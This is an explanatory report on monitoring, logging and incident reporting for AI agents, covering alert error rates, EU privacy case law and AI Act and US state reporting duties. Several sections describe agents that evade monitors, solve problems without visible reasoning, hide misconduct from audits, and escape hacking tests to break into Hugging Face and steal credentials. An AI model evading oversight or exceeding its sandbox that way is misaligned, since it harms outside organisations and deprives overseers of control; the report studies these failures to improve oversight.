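One of the better sources is *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a survey of 19 institutions by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks. In 2017 these institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or one report for every 25 alerts. At the median institution, 4% of the reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement.

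The alerts' true precision may be higher or lower than the 4% suggested by the first of these figures. Several alerts may lead to a single report, which makes the alerts look worse than they are. A report records a suspicion, and banks have a reason to file doubtful ones because regulators can fine them for filing too few. Banks may also have dismissed alerts that concerned real crimes. The follow-up figure is just as hard to interpret, since the police can use a report without contacting the bank. The institute's members also want lighter reporting duties, so they benefit from figures that make the present system look wasteful.

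Despite these weaknesses, the survey shows that large organisations can operate for years with alerts that mostly lead to no further action, if they pay enough people to review them. It does not estimate how much money laundering the banks missed.

### Can better design remove the errors?

In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) argues that monitors of behaviour will always make mistakes. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 proof that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Some programs comply with a company's policy and others don't, so any monitor that tries to judge compliance must miss some violations, raise some false alarms, or both. McCann expects each additional layer of monitoring to cost more and catch less.

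The theorem shows that no monitor can be right about every conceivable program. It doesn't give an error rate for the programs that agents actually run, and a monitor that made one mistake in a billion sessions would be consistent with it. A company therefore can't use the theorem to judge whether its monitor is good enough.

McCann's proposed remedy, developed at the software company Mashin, is a stricter form of the gateway described earlier. Agents can act only by submitting each intended action as structured data to a single checkpoint. The checkpoint can then test whether a declared payment is below 9,000 euros with a simple comparison, without predicting what a program will do. This can remove errors in applying rules that people can state exactly, but McCann acknowledges that it enforces a bad policy as reliably as a good one.

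### Actions that never reach the monitor

The detection rate covers only sessions that the monitor examines, so a company has to multiply it by coverage to find the share of all prohibited sessions that the monitor catches. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI put the unmonitored share of its internal coding traffic at under 0.1%. It also reports that METR later estimated, with substantial uncertainty in both directions, that 75% to 94% of the agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models through another internal service was eligible for monitoring.

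A monitor that detects 98% of the prohibited sessions it screens would catch about 92% of all prohibited sessions if it screened 94% of them, and 73.5% if it screened 75%. In the second case, 25 of every 100 prohibited sessions would go unscreened, and the monitor would miss one or two of the rest. Extending its coverage would then catch far more prohibited sessions than improving its detection rate.

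This calculation assumes that misconduct is equally common in monitored and unmonitored traffic. It could be more common in unmonitored traffic, because unusual set-ups tend to have fewer safeguards of every kind.

### Models are becoming harder to monitor

A detection rate measured on last year's models may no longer apply. The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term monitorability for how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening in the models the institute tests before release. In the full technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had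 anticipated.

Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor with less to read. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the report, also describes a simulated test in which the monitor could see only the models' actions, and recent models evaded it more often than earlier ones did. The tests were artificial, and some used models with their safeguards switched off, so they don't show how often models evade monitors in ordinary use. The institute still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

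A company that looked only at its alerts could easily overlook such a decline. Suppose the detection rate in the million-session example fell from 98% to 70%. The number of missed sessions would rise from two a day to 30, but the total number of alerts would fall by only 28, from 10,097 to 10,069. Random variation alone would typically change the number of false alarms by about 100 from one day to the next. Precision would still be around 1%.

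### Counting the misses

A company can count false alarms by having people check its alerts. Misses produce no alerts, so the company has to look for them among sessions that appear harmless.

The company can estimate the monitor's detection rate by adding sessions it knows are prohibited and counting how many raise an alert. If the monitor caught 196 out of 200, the estimate would be 98%, with a margin of error from about 95% to 99%. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that searching past logs for misconduct has its own error rate, whereas software can verify misconduct with certainty if researchers build the opportunity for it into the test. This wasn't possible for the paper's own subject, invented citations.

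Planted cases measure the whole process only if they go through all of it. If the first layer flags 98% of them, but a later filter discards a fifth of those as unimportant, people see only about 78%. The cases should also be as varied as real misconduct, which is difficult because their writers can include only what they have thought of. An agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test.

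Random samples can turn up misconduct that nobody thought to plant. OpenAI, for example, sends a random 5% of unflagged activity for closer checks. Sampling works well when misses are fairly common, but in the million-session example there are only two a day among nearly 990,000 unflagged sessions. A 5% sample would include a missed session on about one day in ten. To be 95% sure of including at least one on a given day, the company would have to examine 78% of unflagged sessions. The closer check would also raise false alarms. At a rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag about 495 of the 49,495 sessions in the 5% sample every day, so people would have to confirm its findings before anyone used them in an estimate.

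Besides pooling samples from many days, the company can sample more heavily where misconduct is more likely or would do more damage, such as in sessions that involve payments. It then has to weight each session according to how likely it was to be selected, or the estimate will be too high.

A third method estimates the detection rate by comparing the monitor's flags with a separate source, such as employee reports. If employees reported 20 prohibited sessions and the monitor had flagged 15 of them, the best estimate would be 75%. This assumes that the two sources are independent. If both mainly detect the obvious cases, the true rate is lower.

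All these methods become less reliable if agents hide their misconduct from the closer check too. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) use an economic model to study this problem. They find that even rare random audits can deter misconduct, as long as the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and agents can't learn in advance which sessions will be audited. They also find that stronger auditing makes agents that still commit violations hide them better. Fewer detected violations could therefore mean that agents are behaving better or concealing more.

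## How much recording and screening is proportionate?

Longer and fuller logs make it easier to trace an action, measure error rates and find what a monitor missed. They also contain a lot about people who have done nothing wrong. The log of the freight booking shows how J. Brandt in the logistics department works, whom the manufacturer supplies in Jakarta and what the broker charges. It may include the customer's contact details, even though the customer never chose to deal with an agent. An agent that manages someone's email or medical appointments leaves a far more intimate record.

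### Does software have privacy to invade?

Recording everything the freight agent does can intrude on people's privacy, because the agent acts on a person's authority. This weakens the argument that everything can be recorded because an agent is software and has no private life. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats human users as the source of an agent's authority, and argues that people should be able to trace every consequential action to one of those users and contest it afterwards. A log that meets this standard also records what particular people asked for, so the identifiers and task numbers that make an action traceable make the log more intrusive. Chan and colleagues warn that whoever collects such information could use it for excessive surveillance or sell it.

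A developer that tests an agent in a sandbox with invented customers can keep the whole record for years with little effect on anyone's privacy. Several of the incidents of 2026 began in tests of this kind. Once an agent escapes the sandbox, though, its log can fill up with other people's data, as happened with the credentials from Hugging Face.

### The European test in six steps

The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life and personal data, and its Article 52(1) sets the conditions for limiting these rights. The article follows the European Convention on Human Rights, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's guidance for lawmakers, EDPS (2025). Courts in Britain, Norway and Switzerland therefore apply a related test. An earlier quick guide, EDPS (2020), treats collecting, storing, using and disclosing personal data as limitations on these rights,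 so storing a log needs a justification even if nobody reads it.

The EU's highest court asks, in substance, six questions about such a measure:

1. Does a law authorise it and define its scope?
2. Does it leave the essence of the right intact?
3. Does it serve an aim of general interest, or protect other people's rights?
4. Is it suitable, meaning that it can contribute to the aim?
5. Is it limited to what is strictly necessary?
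6. Is the aim important enough to justify an intrusion this serious?

A measure must pass all six tests. Suppose a law required someone to read every agent's messages to prevent double bookings. The law would pass the suitability test, since a reader would catch some double bookings. It would fail the necessity test, because a broker's system could reject a second booking with the same task number without anyone reading messages.

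### Three rulings on mass data

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a directive that required phone and internet companies to keep metadata for between six months and two years. Metadata shows who contacted whom, when, where and by what means, but not what they said. The Court accepted that the data could help investigators, even though criminals could use services that the directive didn't cover. It also found that the directive left the essence of the right to privacy intact, because the companies did not store content.

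The Court declared the directive invalid because it failed the necessity test. It covered practically the entire European population, including people with no link to serious crime, and made no exception for communications under professional secrecy. It set no objective limits on which officials could see the data, and it didn't require a court or independent body to approve access first.

The Court also observed that metadata, taken as a whole, can reveal people's habits, movements and relationships. The same applies to metadata about agents' actions. If someone's agent contacts a divorce lawyer, a letting agency and a removal firm in one week, the list of tool calls suggests that the person is separating from their spouse, even without the content of the messages.

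In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed automated analysis of all users' traffic and location data to find possible terrorists only while a country faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The analysis must be strictly limited in time, and a court or independent body must be able to review the decision to use it and issue a binding ruling. Because such software makes mistakes, a person must re-examine each positive result before the authorities act against the individual.

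*Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, is the closest of the three to screening agents, because it dealt with a working system of alerts. Under another EU directive, airlines send their booking data to a national unit, whose software compares each passenger with lists of wanted people and with criteria for suspicious travel. Staff review the matches before passing any to the police or other authorities. The Court upheld the directive, but only by interpreting it narrowly.

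The unit's criteria must take account of circumstances that point to innocence as well as guilt. The unit must also fix them in advance, which rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The Court added that if nobody can tell why a program produced a match, staff can't review it properly and the passenger can't challenge it in court.

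Staff must check every match individually, using objective written criteria, and must discard it if they find no reasonable suspicion. Passengers must be able to understand enough about how the criteria work to decide whether to go to court, but the authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves during the administrative procedure.

The directive let the units keep everyone's data for five years. The Court accepted keeping the data of all passengers on flights into and out of the EU for six months. After that, a unit may keep a passenger's data only if there is objective evidence that the passenger poses a risk, such as a match that staff have confirmed.

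### How often passenger screening was wrong

The Court stated that at least five out of six of the people identified by the software in 2018 and 2019 proved to be incorrect matches. It relied on a review of the directive by the European Commission (2020), which gives these figures:

| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of passengers the software matched | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| Share of passengers whose match staff confirmed | 0.04% | 0.11% |
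| Share of matches that staff did not confirm | 84% | 81% |

The last row is calculated from the other two. The Court's figure of five out of six is 83%, which matches 2018 and slightly overstates the errors in 2019.

A confirmed match means staff passed the case on, not that the passenger had committed a crime, so the share of matches that led to a real offender could be much lower than 19%. Some rejected matches may also have been correct. The EDPB (2021), a board of European data protection authorities, explained that booking data often lacks a date of birth, so staff may be unable to tell whether a passenger is the wanted person or someone with the same name.

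Even a small percentage of passengers can be a lot of people. The board applied the 2019 rates to 924 million air passengers and estimated about 5.5 million matches a year, of which staff would reject 4.4 million. The estimate is rough because the passenger total is from 2018, may include flights outside the system and counts frequent flyers more than once.

The Court held that these errors made the system less suitable but not unsuitable, because the software had identified some passengers who posed a real risk. Suitability depended mainly on whether the human review worked properly. A monitor for agents would therefore not fail the test just because most of its alerts were false. Its designers would need to show that reviewers catch false alerts before they harm anyone, and that the reviewers' findings are used to reduce the number of false alerts.

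### What carries over to agents

All three cases concern duties that states imposed. The German manufacturer can log its own agent for its own purposes without passing this form of the Charter test. If a law required it to give the log to a public body, the test would apply in full.

Monitoring agents also has a different aim. The Court accepts a serious intrusion to fight terrorism and serious crime, but not to fight crime in general. Most of what goes wrong with agents is less serious still, such as choosing the wrong port or exceeding a budget. A state could perhaps justify mass screening to catch agents that break into hospitals, but hardly to catch shipping errors.

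Necessity is harder to show for agents than for air passengers, because operators have more alternatives to intrusive monitoring. They can build a spending limit into an agent, give it a token that expires after one payment, or have the gateway record whether a payment was within the limit instead of the amount. To collect less data, Chan and colleagues also suggest monitoring only high-stakes areas, such as finance and law, or recording that an agent used a tool without recording what it sent or received. Under the second option, the freight agent's log would show that it had made a booking but not that it had overspent.

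The limit on self-learning systems rests partly on the word "pre-determined" in the passenger directive, so it isn't a general ban on screening with AI. A probe whose weights stay fixed until people approve an update would probably meet that requirement. The auditing design from the screening section, in which a second model rewrites the selection rules, would resemble what the Court excluded if nobody reviewed the changes. The Court's concern about unexplained matches applies to both designs. For example, a probe's score of 3.9 doesn't explain why something was flagged.

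It is difficult for people to review every alert when an agent can book and pay within a second. A reasonable compromise is to let software pause an action briefly but require a person to decide on any lasting restriction. A ten-minute pause in a booking seldom harms anyone, but a frozen bank account can stop a small company from paying its staff.

### Private operators, and the American approach

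A European company that voluntarily logs its agents' actions still has to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It needs a specific purpose, may collect only the personal data that the purpose requires, and must delete or anonymise the data when it is no longer needed. Companies often rely on their "legitimate interests" as the legal basis, but must weigh these against the interests of the people affected. Employees' consent is usually a weak alternative, because they can't easily refuse their employer. The regulation also restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

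The GDPR protects people, not companies. The manufacturer's 9,000-euro limit is a business secret rather than personal data, so its protection depends on trade-secret law and contracts.

The United States has no general federal equivalent, and its constitution restricts government searches, not record-keeping by companies. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the numbers they dial, because they give them to the phone company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it declined to extend this reasoning to a phone's location history, and held that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of it. Neither case limits how long a company may keep such records. Fabbrini (2015), in *Human Rights in the Digital Age*, draws lessons from *Digital Rights Ireland* for American surveillance law.

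The difference between European and American law matters for agents because private companies usually hold the logs first. European law governs whether a company should have the log at all, while American constitutional law mostly applies when an official asks for it. Some American states, including California, also have privacy laws that limit what companies may collect and keep.

### Two schemes for the freight booking

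Suppose a government is considering two schemes for recording what agents do. Under the first, every operator sends the full content of its agents' sessions to a central body, which screens it and keeps it for five years. Under the second, the manufacturer and the broker each keep metadata for 90 days. The content stays encrypted on the manufacturer's servers for the same period, and staff may open it only after an alert.

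| Question | Central archive | Local records |
|---|---|---|
| Essence of the right | Doubtful, because a public body has everyone's content | Probably intact |
| Aim | Serious crime would qualify, but ordinary mistakes would not | Settling disputes and detecting fraud or mistakes |
| Suitability | Good, especially for patterns across companies | Good for actions that raise an alert, poor for the rest |
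| Strict necessity | Fails, because it treats every session alike | Plausible, if the rules on opening content are strict |
| Balance | Poor | Reasonable for an agent that can spend money |

The central archive could be unlawful regardless of its five-year retention period. In *Schrems* (2015), the Court held that a law giving public authorities generalised access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. A court would probably treat an employee's messages to an agent, or an agent's emails to a broker, as communications, though it might not treat every tool call as one.

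The archive would also consist almost entirely of harmless records. At ten bookings a day and 250 working days a year, it would hold 12,500 of the manufacturer's bookings after five years, while the local scheme would hold about 600 at any time. If one booking in 10,000 were prohibited, the archive would be keeping all 12,500 to capture one or two prohibited ones.

The local scheme also has a weakness, because its protection depends on how often the alerts are wrong. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions, staff will open about one session every two working weeks for each employee who starts ten a day. They would soon be reading a good part of the company's correspondence with its agents.

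Opening the content in stages reduces this problem. If the freight agent made eighteen bookings in a day, the manufacturer could proceed as follows:

1. Software compares the metadata with the threshold and raises an alert.
2. An analyst looks at the metadata and sees eighteen bookings, all for one destination.
3. If this doesn't explain the alert, the analyst records a reason and opens the booking requests, with names masked.
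4. To see the names or the whole trace, the analyst needs approval from someone outside the monitoring team.
5. An outside authority can obtain specific records only with approval from a court or independent body, except in an emergency, when the review follows soon afterwards.

Many alerts would end at the second stage. The last stage follows the Court's rule that whoever approves access to older passenger data must be independent of whoever requests it.

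The Court of Justice of the European Union's *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024) supports a similar separation in storage. France wanted its copyright authority to identify the people behind internet addresses used for illegal file-sharing. The Court allowed this only if the stored data could not be combined into a profile, for example because providers kept identities, addresses and traffic data in "genuinely watertight" separation. Before the authority could link a repeat offender to the titles of the works, a court or independent body had to review the request, and software alone could not do the review. An independent body also had to check regularly how reliably the system detected offences. The manufacturer could similarly encrypt names and message content with different keys and give each key to a different person.

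### What a false alarm costs

A person or company flagged by a false alarm may lose much more than the ten minutes of a reviewer's time that most calculations of error rates count. If an alert holds up the payment to the broker over a weekend, the twelve crates may miss their ship and the manufacturer its deadline. J. Brandt may have to explain the booking to a manager, who may later remember the suspicion but forget that it was unfounded. If the manufacturer shares the alert with its bank or other brokers, correcting it means contacting everyone who received it. Chan and colleagues add that services might shut out agents that do not come from approved providers, which would leave users with fewer agents to choose from.

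These burdens fall unevenly. Suppose a monitor flags 0.5% of harmless sessions at established companies and 2% at new ones, because new companies have short histories and unfamiliar suppliers. If two-thirds of all harmless sessions come from established companies, the overall false alarm rate is 1%, which doesn't show that harmless sessions at new companies are four times as likely to be flagged.

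The same thing can happen between groups of people. A bank might flag agents that send money to countries where it has few customers. The rule doesn't mention anyone's origin, but it would mostly affect people who support relatives abroad. In *Ligue des droits humains*, the Court held that even neutrally worded criteria must not put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication*, an analysis of the judgment, notes that the Court saw risks of discrimination in the automatic processing. Manual review can also discriminate, since a reviewer who expects one group to be guilty will confirm more of its alerts.

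The European Commission reported that passenger units filter out sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, and argued that screening criteria therefore can't be based on it. Filtering addresses direct discrimination, but a neutral rule can still affect one group more than another. Filtering also makes that effect harder to measure, because comparing error rates between groups requires knowing who belongs to them. An auditor could make the comparison with a small sample of volunteers who disclose this information for that purpose alone.

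### New uses and theft

People tend to find new uses for a large store of data. Belgium's passenger data law, for example, also covered intelligence work, border control and illegal immigration. The Court held that the directive's list of purposes was exhaustive, and that a country could not keep the data in a single database that officials also consulted for other purposes.

Agent logs collected for safety are tempting to use for other purposes. A manager could use them to find out which employees delegate most of their work, and a tax office could search them for undeclared sales. People who expected such uses would probably switch to unmonitored agents, even if each use seemed reasonable by itself. Monitoring would then cover less agent activity, so strict limits on how logs may be used help detection as well as privacy.

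A log is also worth stealing, since it can contain prices, bank details and sometimes passwords. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court criticised the directive for letting companies consider cost when deciding how well to protect the data, and for not ensuring that the data was irreversibly destroyed at the end of the retention period.

Whether a central archive is riskier than local storage depends on how well each is protected and how long it keeps records. Suppose 1,000 companies use agents. A well-guarded central archive has a 1% chance of a complete theft each year, while each company's own store has a 3% chance. On average, thieves would obtain the records of 10 companies a year from the archive and 30 from the local stores. But the archive holds five years of each company's records, while the local stores hold about a quarter of a year. The expected annual loss is therefore 50 company-years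 of records from the archive and 7.5 from the local stores. If the archive kept records for only 90 days, its expected loss would fall to 2.5. In this example, the retention period matters more than the location, although only the archive could lose every company's records at once.

The company can delete messages without breaking the hash chain described earlier if the chain includes a fingerprint of each message instead of the message itself. If the company keeps the fingerprints, auditors could still check the order and integrity of the entries, though they could no longer read what the agent wrote.

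### The case for keeping everything

The best argument for wide recording is that investigators can't know in advance what they will need. The match between OpenAI's and Hugging Face's evidence depended partly on the network name of a package server, which nobody would have put on a list of data worth keeping. A malicious document can also stay in an agent's memory for weeks before it has any effect.

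The Commission made a similar argument for keeping passenger data for five years. Investigations often take years, and investigators may identify a suspect long after a journey. In one example, two people arrested for drug trafficking denied knowing each other, but booking data showed that they had travelled together 20 times in two years. The Commission also argued that units need a long history of ordinary travel to refine their criteria, and that false matches intrude on people more than storage does. If both points are right, keeping more data could reduce the total intrusion by reducing false matches.

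This last point is strong, but it doesn't require keeping everyone's full records. The manufacturer's threshold of 17.5 bookings a day is based on an average and a standard deviation, and the company can keep those two numbers after deleting the messages. More complex models need more detailed records, but those records often don't need to include names.

The individual cases are also weaker evidence than they seem. The EDPB objected that the Commission presented only thirteen cases and gave few details. In at least one, an ordinary border check would have identified the wanted man anyway, and the booking data only gave the police more time to prepare. Successful cases can't show how often a shorter period would have been enough.

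The incidents of 2026 are a better test for agents, and they suggest that the local scheme's 90-day limit is too short. Services Australia confirmed the weakness in its portal 88 days after the Medicare breach, so 90-day logs would have left it two days to save the evidence. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, and it did so by reviewing old runs, not by following up an alert. Sealing content until there is an alert would have prevented that discovery, so the scheme needs an exception for random samples and for targeted searches after a related incident.

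The six months that the Court accepted for all passengers would have covered both delays. That is a sensible starting point for sealed content from agents that can spend money or change other organisations' systems. Sessions linked to a confirmed alert or an open dispute should be stored for longer. An agent that only looks up sailing times needs a much shorter period. Developers' own test runs justify much longer periods, because they usually involve few outsiders and have produced some of the most serious incidents.

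The evidence for keeping logs for six months is still thin, because discovery delays are known only for incidents that have been found. Some others will never be found if companies delete the logs. Companies could measure part of how much information is lost this way, without keeping anyone's content, by counting the justified requests they can't answer because the logs are gone. If many of these requests concerned actions seven or eight months old, six months would be too short.

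## What does the law require to be logged and reported?

The European Union's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. This rule will apply from December 2027 at the earliest and will cover few agents. Duties to report incidents have come sooner. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU required such reports for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Three American states have since enacted their own laws. Almost all of these duties require a company to report to a regulator, and they seldom require anyone to warn an organisation that an agent has broken into.

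### The EU's timetable

Under the Act, a "provider" develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, and a "deployer" uses a system in its work. In the freight example, the American developer is the provider of the model and the German manufacturer is a deployer. If the manufacturer built the harness itself, it is probably also the provider of the finished agent.

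Shortly before the rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of them, mainly because the technical standards were late. These are the present dates:

| Article | Who has the duty | Duty | Time limit | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | Build in automatic logging | Lifetime of the system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
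| 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Keep the logs they control | At least six months | Same dates |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Keep the logs they control, monitor the system, pass on serious incidents | At least six months for logs; immediately for incidents | Same dates |
| 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2 August 2026, on paper |
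| 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Track, document and report serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

The 2027 date applies to stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as employment, and the 2028 date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

*Article 12*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logs that help people identify an AI system's risks, follow the system after its sale and monitor its operation. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result. Providers of other systems choose their own fields, so a lawful log could omit the task number and the permission in force,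 which an investigator would need to match that log with another company's.

Providers have to keep logs only if the logs are under their control, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same limit for deployers. The manufacturer would therefore not have to obtain the broker's records. Data protection law can override the six-month minimum. Article 26 also requires deployers to put competent people in charge of the system and to tell affected workers before using it in the workplace. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

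### Why many agents fall outside the logging rules

A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, not on how independently it acts or which other systems it can access. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the sensitive areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk. Most coding agents would not, and neither would the freight agent, although it can spend 9,000 euros in a second.

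A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component. However, the 2026 regulation narrowed that term to exclude systems intended solely for purposes such as assisting users, improving efficiency or automating work, and many agents fit that description.

A high-risk system that a provider puts on the market before the new dates is also exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. This exemption is hard to apply to agents, because an operator may replace the underlying model several times a year while the rest of the system stays the same. The regulation does not specify whether a new model counts as a significant change of design.

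Article 2(8) of the Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking an internal hacking test, so even if the logging articles had already applied, they would probably not have covered those agents.

### Who must report a serious incident in the EU?

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that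 could affect later study of the causes.

Reports normally go to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. Since the 2026 changes, if the same company made both the model and the system, they go to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for AI. For those systems, the AI Office can also order a company to keep data and documents, which could stop it from deleting logs when their normal retention period ends.

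White & Case point out that Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But on the most natural reading, it will bind almost nobody for its first 16 months, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the postponed Chapter III, and the exemption for older systems covers the whole Act apart from its bans on certain practices.

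Article 55 matters more for the incidents of 2026. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Holistic AI's *Article 55* gives the reporting deadline as "without undue delay", with no number of days. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets deadlines in days for the companies that sign it. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model.

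The Code also refers to "near misses", a category that the Act lacks. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that the Code mentions them three times, as a reason to reassess risks or update safety documents. Companies have to take near misses into account internally, but the reporting commitment covers only serious incidents.

### Was the Hugging Face break-in a "serious incident"?

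OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) describes the step more narrowly, as requests for information. The requests cover the Hugging Face break-in and a case in which an Anthropic model entered three outside organisations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. A request for information is an early step and does not imply a finding that either company broke the law.

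It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in at all, because the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition and warns that the Act leaves many of its terms vague. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
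- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Fischer and Presta write that the break-in arguably produced none of these, and they link to a *Lawfare* article in support. However, the summary of that article, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026), states that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

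The third result most plausibly creates a duty to report. The agents obtained credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, and if some of these identified individuals, the theft may have breached data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The fourth is a weaker basis because, although Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, it is doubtful that this was serious harm to property. Guidelines from the Commission also count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The guidelines are not binding, as Fischer and Presta note, but the five-day limit in the Code, which OpenAI signed, also supports treating such breaches as serious incidents.

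Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers agents that escape from a test. The exemption for testing suggests that it does not. But Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks from both the development and the use of their most capable models. It would be odd if a provider had to manage the risk of an escape during development but never had to report one. The argument based on the exemption is also much weaker once an agent leaves the test and changes a real company's systems.

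Companies currently decide for themselves in such doubtful cases, and OpenAI has not always decided the same way. It filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a little-used German wiki, which Hennis finds hard to fit into any of the four categories. For another incident, known as "RubyGems", Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports a Commission spokesperson as saying that the AI Office was in contact with the company but had received no formal report. Hennis suggests that a company might report more than it must partly because, under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A company that fails to report a qualifying incident could be fined, and fines under this part of the Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

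### Three American state laws

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agent has broken out of a test, according to Fischer and Presta. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to four layers of controls and audits in a White House accord in September 2026, but the reporting duties are mostly in state law:

| Law | Applies from | Normal deadline |
|---|---|---|
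| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Start of 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | 72 hours |

All three laws target the developers of the most advanced models. California's covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, so a manufacturer that only uses such a model has no duty under it.

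California, New York and Illinois differ more in their reporting deadlines than in how they define a reportable incident. California requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two involve death or bodily injury, one from unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and the other from loss of control over the model. A third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met it.

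The fourth kind requires no injury and comes closest to the events of July. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to cause it. OpenAI's agents evaded controls during an evaluation, but that evaluation was designed to test hacking skill rather than deception. The increase in catastrophic risk would be harder to prove, since the agents were mainly trying to get a better score.

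A shorter deadline would have made a difference in the Medicare case only if the definition had covered the breach. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August. Counting from that date, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 August and a 15-day limit on 27 August, both well before OpenAI told the agency. Even then, the report would have gone to officials in an American state, who might not have passed it on to Australia.

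### The problem of intent

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, doesn't require anyone to log or report anything. To convict someone under it, prosecutors must prove that the person intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond the access they had. An AI agent can't be prosecuted, and if one broke into a computer on its own initiative, Fischer and Presta see no clearly responsible party.

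The difficulty largely disappears when a person wanted the break-in. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign chose its targets and used Claude as a tool. The difficulty is greatest when staff set up a test they believed was isolated and learned of the break-in afterwards. They may have been careless about where the agent might go, but that is not the same as intending to enter someone else's computer.

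In an intermediate case, staff receive an alert and let the agent continue. Their knowledge would then be evidence of intent, although a prosecutor would still have to show that they meant the access to happen. Logs and alerts could therefore increase a company's legal exposure, because they record what its staff knew and when. That could discourage companies from monitoring, which is a good reason not to leave it entirely to their choice.

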